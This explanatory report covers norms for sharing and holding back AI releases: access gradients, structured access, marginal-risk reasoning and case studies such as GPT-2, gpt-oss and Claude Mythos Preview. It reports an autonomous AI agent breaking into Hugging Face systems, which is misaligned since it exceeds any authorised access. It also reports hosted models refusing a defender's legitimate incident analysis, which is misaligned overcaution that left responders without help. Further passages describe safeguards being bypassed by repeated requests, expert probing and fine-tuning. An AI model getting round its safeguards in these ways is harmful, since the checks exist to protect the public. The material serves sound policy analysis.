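# Norms for sharing data and holding back releases in AI development

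## What developers share, what they hold back and which rules apply

Companies, universities and volunteer groups that build artificial intelligence (AI) gather data, train models on it, write up what they learn and release products. At each step they decide what to share with outsiders. Norms, or shared rules of conduct, guide these decisions. They may rest on custom, a published policy, a contract, a funder's condition or a law. Some norms favor sharing, as when a conference asks authors to post their code. Others favor release restraint, which means withholding, delaying or limiting access to something because releasing it could cause harm.

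The norms for sharing and for holding back conflict because much AI is dual-use, meaning it is useful for protection or research but also for causing harm. A program that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in. Much AI is also worth money, which makes the reasons for withholding it harder to judge. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, conceded that legitimate concern about harm is difficult to distinguish from an effort to protect valuable intellectual property.

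### Four things to release or withhold

Developers make separate decisions about data, models, research findings and product features, and the four differ in whether a developer can undo a release.

Data means the text, images or measurements a model learns from. A developer can publish a dataset, publish only a description of it, or keep both private. A developer that later withdraws a dataset can remove only its own copy. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took down an image-labeling dataset that contained derogatory slurs, and apologized, but it could not delete the copies other people had already downloaded.

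A model is a program whose behavior depends on numerical parameters, called weights, that are set during training. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and the developer cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also bypass or remove the built-in safeguards through further training, at little cost. With hosted use, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. After launch, the host can still monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards or retire the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*), none of which the developer can do with a downloaded copy.

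Other developers can copy a hosted model's capabilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Senior US officials complained in July 2026 that Chinese companies had done this with Claude and ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, which added that nobody knew how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. A host can close a suspected copier's account but cannot take back the outputs already collected.

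Research findings include new methods, newly discovered weaknesses and the results of safety tests. A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a finding until another group publishes the same thing, but it cannot take back a finding that others have read. Developers also seek a say in what outsiders report. In October 2026 RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, relaying a Reuters story, reported that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve the reports of new outside evaluators, and that OpenAI usually removes confidential information from such reports.

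Product features are the easiest to reverse because the company runs the service and can switch them off to prevent further harm, though this doesn't undo harm already done. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after its 2016 launch because users had taught it to produce abuse. A company can also limit a feature from the start. Google's image-analysis service recognized the faces of only a fixed set of celebrities, and Google restricted which customers could use that feature.

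### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, whereas public argument tends to sort models into just open and closed. When a system is fully closed, only its developer can use it, and outsiders may not know that it exists. In a gradual or staged release, the developer releases the system in steps, to more people or with more capability each time, with a check between steps (OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the usual example). Hosted access lets people use a model through a web page or chat window. Access through an application programming interface (API) also lets outside software send requests, and sometimes lets customers adapt the model. With downloadable access, the developer releases the weights but withholds other components, such as the training data. A fully open release includes every component,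 as with the language model GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI.

Staged release differs from the other entries in this list because it describes a schedule more than a degree of access. Solaiman treats gating, the selection of who may use a system, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating works poorly for downloads because users can pass the files on. Leaks can also disrupt a staged release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form first and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

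Solaiman divides an AI system into the model itself, the components that help outsiders analyze its risks (such as data documentation or test results) and the components that help them rebuild it (such as training code). Most models marketed as open source supply only the final weights, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes. They don't meet the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, reports that critics call this gap "open washing". The critics have a point about transparency, since nobody can check or rebuild a model from its weights alone. But the weights matter most for misuse, so a release that doesn't meet the definition may be as risky as one that does.

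### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, provides a theory for the middle of Solaiman's range. The theory starts from a problem with sharing technical information selectively, which is that no amount of disclosure can limit users to beneficial ends. They either know too little to run the system or enough to use it as they like. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could not generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

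Shevlane proposes structured access, in which people use a model only through an interface that the developer controls, without possessing the model itself. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through the model's design or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version without the restrictions. The second kind protects the first, because users could otherwise remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

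Developers now differ in how strictly they apply the idea. In April 2026 Anthropic was keeping a model called Mythos unreleased, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar skill at cyberattacks, to the public but reserved the riskiest requests for vetted users. OpenAI's arrangement is a form of trusted access, which limits hosted use to vetted people or organizations. It works only if users cannot bypass the controls. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a way around the safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

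Another objection is that structured access concentrates power in the developer, which may have a commercial interest in who gets access. Shevlane replies that open release does not distribute control either, because it lets each user use the technology but gives them no power over how others use it. Having governments or independent bodies set the terms of access would answer the objection in principle, but the developer still decides where no such body exists.

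### Why machine learning publishes openly

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, adopted the habits of academic science. *Perspectives from India* (2023) traces research openness to the scientific norms that the sociologist Robert Merton described and to the role of skepticism in science, because colleagues cannot test a result they cannot inspect. Machine learning became more open than many other fields. In 2001, forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in support of a free competitor, which *EleutherAI* (2022) treats as a turning point. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) credits free access to papers with helping to produce many improvements to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

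Sharing was also associated with professional success. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023) found in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* that the most cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, consistently came with open code. The correlation does not show that releasing code led to more citations, but it gave ambitious researchers little reason to withhold their code.

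The custom of sharing applied more strongly to methods than to trained models. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two top conferences. About 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most (59%) also wanted institutions to discuss possible harms before publishing. Only 17% of those contacted took part, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion at the time.

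The commercial value of research then put pressure on the custom of open publication. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. Google researchers had introduced the transformer in a freely available paper in 2017. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) carries an extract in which one current researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing such papers now.

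### Early guidance on publication

The Partnership on AI tried to write norms for research that might do harm. It asked researchers to consider who might misuse a result and whether those people had the skill, money and computing power to do so. It also asked them to consider how someone could modify the system and how soon another group would make the same discovery. In one exercise, it asked them to imagine regretting publication a year later, and then to imagine regretting the decision not to publish.

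Partnership on AI also set out options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Authors could publish after a delay, on a fixed date or in response to a trigger such as a rival's approaching publication. They could also vary the audience, the components released or the permitted uses. The 2021 white paper added advice for research leaders and conferences. It recommended that ordinary reviewers judge how seriously authors had engaged with the consequences of their work, and that a separate panel decide whether the risk justified holding a paper back, because authors would have a reason to hide the worst risks if one review did both.

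There was no penalty for ignoring this guidance, and the Partnership gave hypothetical examples of the problems that could result. In one, a developer delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without them. In another, a company claims that an overly restrictive release policy is socially responsible when its purpose is to protect intellectual property.

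### Who can punish a breach

Norms about release come from at least six sources, and the source largely determines who can act when a developer ignores the rule.

| Source of the norm | Example | Who can punish a breach, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Research custom | Machine-learning researchers make their papers free to read | Peers, through criticism and lost standing |
| Company policy | Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on certain papers | The employer, through discipline or dismissal |
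| Contract or license | Meta's license terms against military use of its open-weight models | The rights holder, by going to court or ending access |
| Funder or journal condition | The impact statements that NeurIPS required of authors in 2020 | The funder, by stopping money; the journal or conference, by rejecting the paper |
| Industry pledge | Google's public commitments on AI safety reporting | The press, legislators and customers, through damage to reputation |
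| Law | The European Union's AI Act | Regulators and courts, through legal penalties |

The right to punish a breach is useful only if its holder can detect the breach and is willing to act on it. Licenses on downloadable models are hard to enforce because the owner has to find violations without seeing what users do on their own machines, and then pay for a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military users allegedly adapted Meta's models despite an express prohibition. Conferences can act more quickly by rejecting papers, as NeurIPS did with four on ethical grounds in 2020, but this does not affect a company that does not want to publish there. Funders can influence more of a laboratory's daily work, and genomics relied on them to back the Bermuda Principles, its 1996 agreement on rapid data release.

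The sources also overlap. The White House Accord, which President Trump and AI executives signed in 2026, is a pledge backed by a government. A government may also act without a settled rule. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, described press reports in June 2026 that the White House had told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model publicly yet, although there was no defined standard for what made a model safe to release.

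### Stated, followed and binding norms

A norm is stated when someone has put it into words, and followed when developers generally comply with it. It is binding when it changes what a developer does even though the developer would benefit from breaking it.

Google did not follow a norm it had promised to uphold when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on April 2 and that none had appeared a week later. The eventual sanction was public embarrassment. That August, Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments.

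Even when researchers follow a norm, it is harder to establish that a rule made them do so. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers that offered open code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%. Conferences introduced checklists and guidelines on sharing and documentation during this period, but the timing suggests that these did not cause the rise. The researchers compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after each conference acted, for seven kinds of documentation at five conferences. The rate was higher afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, no better than chance.

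Those figures cover only published papers. The share with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues conjecture that companies now submit work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, a company can follow the sharing norm in every paper it publishes and still withhold the work that does give it an advantage. Industry papers documented their work about as well as academic ones, which is consistent with that conjecture but also with a sincere change in companies' habits.

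The clearest evidence that a norm binds developers is a developer complying with it against its own preference, and the GPT-5.6 case comes close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview, and that he had told officials this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. But he also hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, so the episode tested whether OpenAI would comply with a short delay, not an indefinite ban.

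## Deciding whether to hold a model back

A developer with a new dual-use model can publish the weights, host the model for everyone, host it for selected users or keep it private. No common standard tells developers which to choose. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release openly. A developer can make its choice easier to defend, and easier for outsiders to check, by answering five questions in order:

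1. Which capability causes concern? "Cyber capability" is too broad an answer. Finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a network and repairing the flaw are separate tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at the others.
2. Who would gain that capability? The list should include defenders and researchers, and it should separate attackers who have money and skill from those who don't.
3. What substitutes does each group have? A substitute is another route to a comparable capability, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy or independent development.
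4. What do people lose while the developer waits? They may lose research, privacy, cheaper services or protection they would have built with the model.
5. Can the developer reverse the release? A host can withdraw a model, but nobody can recall published weights.

The order matters because substitutes differ by task and by person. For example, an intelligence agency can use a stolen copy of the model, but a volunteer who maintains free software can't because they have to stay within the law.

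### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing substitutes make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to open-weight models. One of its examples is a language model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens. The same information is on the public internet, so a researcher who counts everything the model provides may see a serious danger, but would see very little by counting only what the model adds.

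Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. Next, the analyst presents evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

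Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made from photographs of real people. Open image models let people without editing skills produce pictures of a specific person, some of the models run on a phone, and users can easily get around the safeguards.

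The low estimate for software flaws describes early 2024 and is now outdated. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Developers therefore need to date their estimates of marginal risk and repeat them for each release.

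*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a complete rule for release. It provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and it cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and rival models.

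### Whom a delay holds up

Most arguments for withholding a model depend on a delay that is meant to slow attackers while defenders prepare, and a comparison made on release day leaves that delay out. In 2020 Toby Shevlane, who later proposed structured access, and Allan Dafoe examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Their factors included whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders could understand it and deploy a fix. In software security, disclosure often favors defenders because a program's maker can repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same of AI research, since some of the weaknesses it exposes can't be fixed quickly.

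In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) turns those two factors into a calculation. While a developer withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries (state agencies, organized criminals) and scattered defenders (software maintainers, small organizations) each look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a random time, with a constant average rate per year, λ_S for adversaries and λ_D for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so the illustrative values of 0.95 and 0.70 a year give average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

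Restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes at a faster rate (λ_S) than defenders do (λ_D). Commey proves this by adding up each group's expected time with the capability, giving less weight to later years. The total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where ρ is the yearly discount rate, and it always rises with λ. With ρ at 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of use and defenders about 1.90.

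A developer may care more about the effect of release at a particular date. After t years of restriction, a group still has no substitute with probability e^(−λt). Immediate release would have given that group the capability for certain, so it adds this probability multiplied by the model's usefulness to the group. If the model is equally useful to all groups, the figures after one year are as follows.

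| Group | Substitutes found per year | Chance of having one after a year | Share of the capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | about 0 | about 0 | nearly 1 |

Release therefore adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, who would probably have had something comparable by then. The gap is small and depends on assuming that the model is equally useful to both. Commey's baseline makes it somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), so release adds about 0.43 to adversaries and 0.47 to defenders. If the model were more than about 1.28 times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, release would add more to adversaries. Defenders could also be the group that would get something comparable sooner. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5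 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to adversaries and only 0.22 to defenders.

### Why the calculation does not settle the choice

Opportunists gain the most in the table. These are attackers who would never steal weights or build a model but would use one that is free and easy to run. Whether their gain outweighs the defenders' depends on how many opportunists there are, how much harm each can do, and how much of the defenders' new capability becomes working protection.

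To test how much such things matter, Commey compared controlled access with three ways of eventually publishing the weights, across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of them, and immediate release of weights with default safeguards was best in 43.6%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

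Within the ranges tested, the amount of harm from low-skilled attackers affected the case for restriction more than the speed of skilled ones did. Controlled access won 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. It won 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter of adversary substitution rates and 12.9% in the fastest.

The low-skilled group is also why removable safeguards can be worth having. Commey assumes that sophisticated users strip them out of downloaded weights, but that many casual users won't. In the baseline, Commey assumes that default safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13%. A developer could therefore reasonably publish weights with safeguards that it knows experts will remove.

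The calculation treats the irreversibility of release as a one-time penalty. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding deprives that state of nothing, and release is better if the yearly gain in defense and other benefits, minus the added opportunistic misuse, exceeds ρ times the penalty. With Commey's baseline penalty of 0.38 for safeguarded weights, the net yearly gain has to exceed about 0.13 on the same scale. Someone who thinks that permanent availability could contribute to a catastrophe would use a much larger penalty, but the calculation does not determine how large it should be.

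All of these values are assumptions. Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated actors take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long defenders take to obtain one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long it takes to get from access to tested, working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
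- how much extra protection broad participation produces, and how the cost of attack compares with the cost of defense;
- how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay inside the defender's own systems.

These gaps allow companies to act out of self-interest. A company that sells access earns money from restricting a model whether or not that protects anybody, so it may withhold more than the public interest requires. A company that gives weights away may be trying to undercut a rival's product or set a technical standard, while misuse harms other people. Commey advises assessing the company's gains separately from the public's, which an outside assessor can do even without the missing measurements.

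### How soon an open substitute arrives

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is related to substitution time, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

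The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks that each test one skill, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released 4 months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released just under 7 months earlier. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. One open model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request.

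The gap may no longer be closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI also warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advance that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The lag is shorter for general ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. Its 2024 estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, was 5 to 22 months depending on the task. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, counting back to the first public closed model with the same score.

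DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems in steps before answering, is a good example of a substitute. By Raschka's count, it was 130 days behind when DeepSeek released its weights in January 2025. The license allows almost any use, and DeepSeek also released six smaller versions for people with less computing power. From then on, no American company could keep that level of reasoning ability out of circulation by withholding its own model. Commey adds that R1 may also have increased the number of people able to run such a model, so its release may have created new risk while weakening the case for restraint elsewhere.

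If the average wait for a substitute were 4 to 7 months, substitutes would arrive at a rate of about 1.7 to 3 a year, well above Commey's 0.95 for adversaries. At those rates, withholding a model would keep little from adversaries after a year. But the lag can't simply replace λ_S, because it doesn't account for theft or distillation, which could be faster, and because an open release also gives defenders a substitute, which raises λ_D.

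Hardware can then separate the two groups. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* relays an estimate of a 4.4-month lag from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, but the estimate applies only to models running on hosted services. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on a capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. An intelligence agency with a data center can use the strongest open model on the day it appears, while a small hospital has to rent it, use a weaker one or wait.

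### When hosted models refused a defender

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

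The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. The attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, never left the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident began during one of its own model evaluations. Commey reports that OpenAI later investigated and identified an internal research model, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver. The safeguards on public services therefore hindered the defender without stopping this attacker.

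This is only one incident. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and nobody has estimated how often such refusals happen. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models, so the case is a good argument for having some capable open model available but gives little reason to publish the weights of the strongest one. Hugging Face said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

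Some remedies don't require public release. Commey suggests giving critical organizations a vetted model to run privately, or having providers set up an emergency mode, with logging and a later review, for responders whose identity they have checked.

People also disagree about how much defenders benefit in general. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The dispute is about how long defenders take to get from access to working protection, which is one of the quantities on Commey's list. If Papadatos is right about hospitals, giving them the weights sooner will protect them only if somebody also helps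 them install the defenses.

### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss under a permissive license. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary users could run it. OpenAI could not expect its safeguards to stay in place on other people's computers. Commey notes that it therefore tested gpt-oss after adversarial fine-tuning, or further training intended to bring out harmful abilities, before deciding to publish.

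OpenAI then compared the altered model with rivals' open models in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology, but would not substantially advance the frontier. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release.

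The comparison with rivals' models estimated marginal risk. It showed that withholding gpt-oss would keep little from a capable attacker who could download another model. The comparison with o3 tested whether gpt-oss was acceptable by a standard that did not depend on what rivals had released. OpenAI relied on both, so a developer following its reasoning would need to make both comparisons.

OpenAI's tests provided good evidence about the worst a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss, but much weaker evidence about how many casual users would misuse it or how many defenders would use it. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The result also depended on timing, because open models were much less capable before DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. The same tests would probably have found then that gpt-oss added more to the capabilities already openly available.

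### The rising baseline

The main objection to marginal risk follows from that dependence on dates. Each model that passes the test becomes a substitute that the next developer can point to. If ten releases in a row each add 5% to the existing risk, no single release looks alarming, but the total risk ends up 63% higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small additions eventually lead developers to release something unacceptably dangerous.

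A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The first is fixed, while the second changes with every release, and the paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which they used. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that it is unclear whether a company's baseline includes its own earlier systems, which would let the company use each model to justify releasing the next.

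*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how one company lowering its safeguards could lead many others to lower theirs at the same time. It also disputes the assumption that matching a rival's weaker safeguards adds no risk. Accidents such as bad health advice increase with the number of users, so a second unsafe product can do additional harm even when the first is already on sale.

The usual reply is to keep assessing marginal risk but also set a fixed limit on risk. The *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must decide how much risk is tolerable before they compare a model with its substitutes. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise setting such limits with a margin of safety because estimates of rare disasters are so uncertain. Better defenses can also keep the added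 risk of each new model low, even as the models improve.

This reply works well for the first developer whose model would cross the limit, since withholding the model would still keep the capability out of circulation. It works less well for the second, because once a rival has published weights that exceed the limit, holding back another model cannot bring the total back down, although it may still prevent some accidents and casual misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organizations have no shared baseline, so they may not even agree on whether anyone has already crossed the limit.

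A developer can at least make the drift visible. Commey recommends a written release memorandum that names the period considered, the groups affected, each group's chance of access with and without release, and the evidence for each estimate. It should also name the events that would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs or a failure to deliver promised protections. If the memorandum also compared each model with the same baseline, a reviewer could add up increases that looked small individually.

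## Releasing a model in stages

A developer planning a staged release has to settle five matters:

- who gets the model first (the developer's own staff, outside researchers, defenders or paying customers);
- what those users may do with it;
- what the developer watches, such as misuse, odd behavior by the model or the number of flaws repaired;
- how long the stage lasts;
- what ends it, which could be a date, a test result or a rival's release.

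Developers tend to be vaguest about what ends a stage, but unless they specify this, a stage is hard to tell from an open-ended restriction. The best condition for ending a stage depends on the stage's purpose. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps mainly to learn about the model before larger versions were in circulation. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview mainly to create a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders can use a capability before the public can.

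### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Commey counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the largest weights. In August, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had at first simply withheld the full model and had begun calling this a staged release in May. Some researchers thought this was a smart precaution, and others called it a publicity stunt.

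Releasing GPT-2 one size at a time left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI also let four outside groups analyze the full model before its release. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further.

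The results were mixed. Readers in the Cornell study gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it and 6.07 for the one before that. OpenAI said that the small increase from the previous version made it more inclined to release the full model. But the Middlebury researchers showed that someone could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, although the company had estimated in August that a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

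OpenAI had not said beforehand which results would stop the full release. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, and said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. It went ahead despite the propaganda result and the weak detector, and nobody outside the company can tell what would have stopped it.

By then the restriction was also protecting less. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Larger models than GPT-2 were public by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that other developers would have a complete example to study. Hugging Face, a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and the startup AI21 Labs had already copied the approach, each holding back larger models,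 either their own or OpenAI's. No rule required this, so GPT-2's staged release is fair evidence that restraint can spread by example, at least when developers have much less to gain from a release than they do now.

### From weights to hosted access

OpenAI could have stopped after any of GPT-2's four steps, but it could not have reversed one, because each step put model weights on other people's computers. Developers now mostly use the term "staged release" for hosted models. The model may stay the same between stages while the group of users grows or the limits on them loosen. For example, a host might at first cap the number of requests or refuse to let customers train the model further. If something goes wrong, the host can return to the earlier limits.

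The newer usage is more flexible but vaguer, since a company can describe any waiting list as a staged release. A narrow first stage is most informative when the model is much more capable than what people can already use and the developer doubts its own testing. It won't reveal much if the model adds little or the tests have already found the important problems.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Anyone could use the hosted model immediately, so defenders got no head start over attackers. The delay only postponed when users could run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Few could do so even then, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, as Commey notes, Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized processors.

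### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff were the first to use Mythos Preview. The model looked unusually capable early in training, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, its first of this kind, before allowing wide internal use. Staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the official announcement. The company later found problems in its own safety processes. A day is a short time to look for serious misalignment, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that the decision about internal use may have been the most important of all, because a badly misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before any outsider had used it.

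Anthropic then found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. On April 7 the company announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

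The company's main argument was that defenders should repair the most important software before similar capabilities spread. It expected that to happen before long, perhaps to developers that would not deploy them safely. It would release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these safeguards on a less capable model.

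The security expert Bruce Schneier (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*) called Project Glasswing a fantastic public-relations move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Outside tests support Anthropic on the related skill of carrying out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. This result doesn't contradict Schneier's claim about finding flaws, but it is a good reason for caution by itself.

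Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction. Under the policy, the company had assessed the risks from biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Mowshowitz found it alarming that the policy had not caught the danger from cyberattacks. He added that a company with good judgment would hold the model back anyway, and that a written policy would not protect the public if the company lacked that judgment.

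Anthropic's decision therefore shows that a developer can restrict a release without a rule requiring it to. It is weaker evidence that the company's rules constrain it, because they would have allowed a general release. Because no written threshold had triggered the restriction, Anthropic also had no such threshold for deciding when to lift it.

### Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted users

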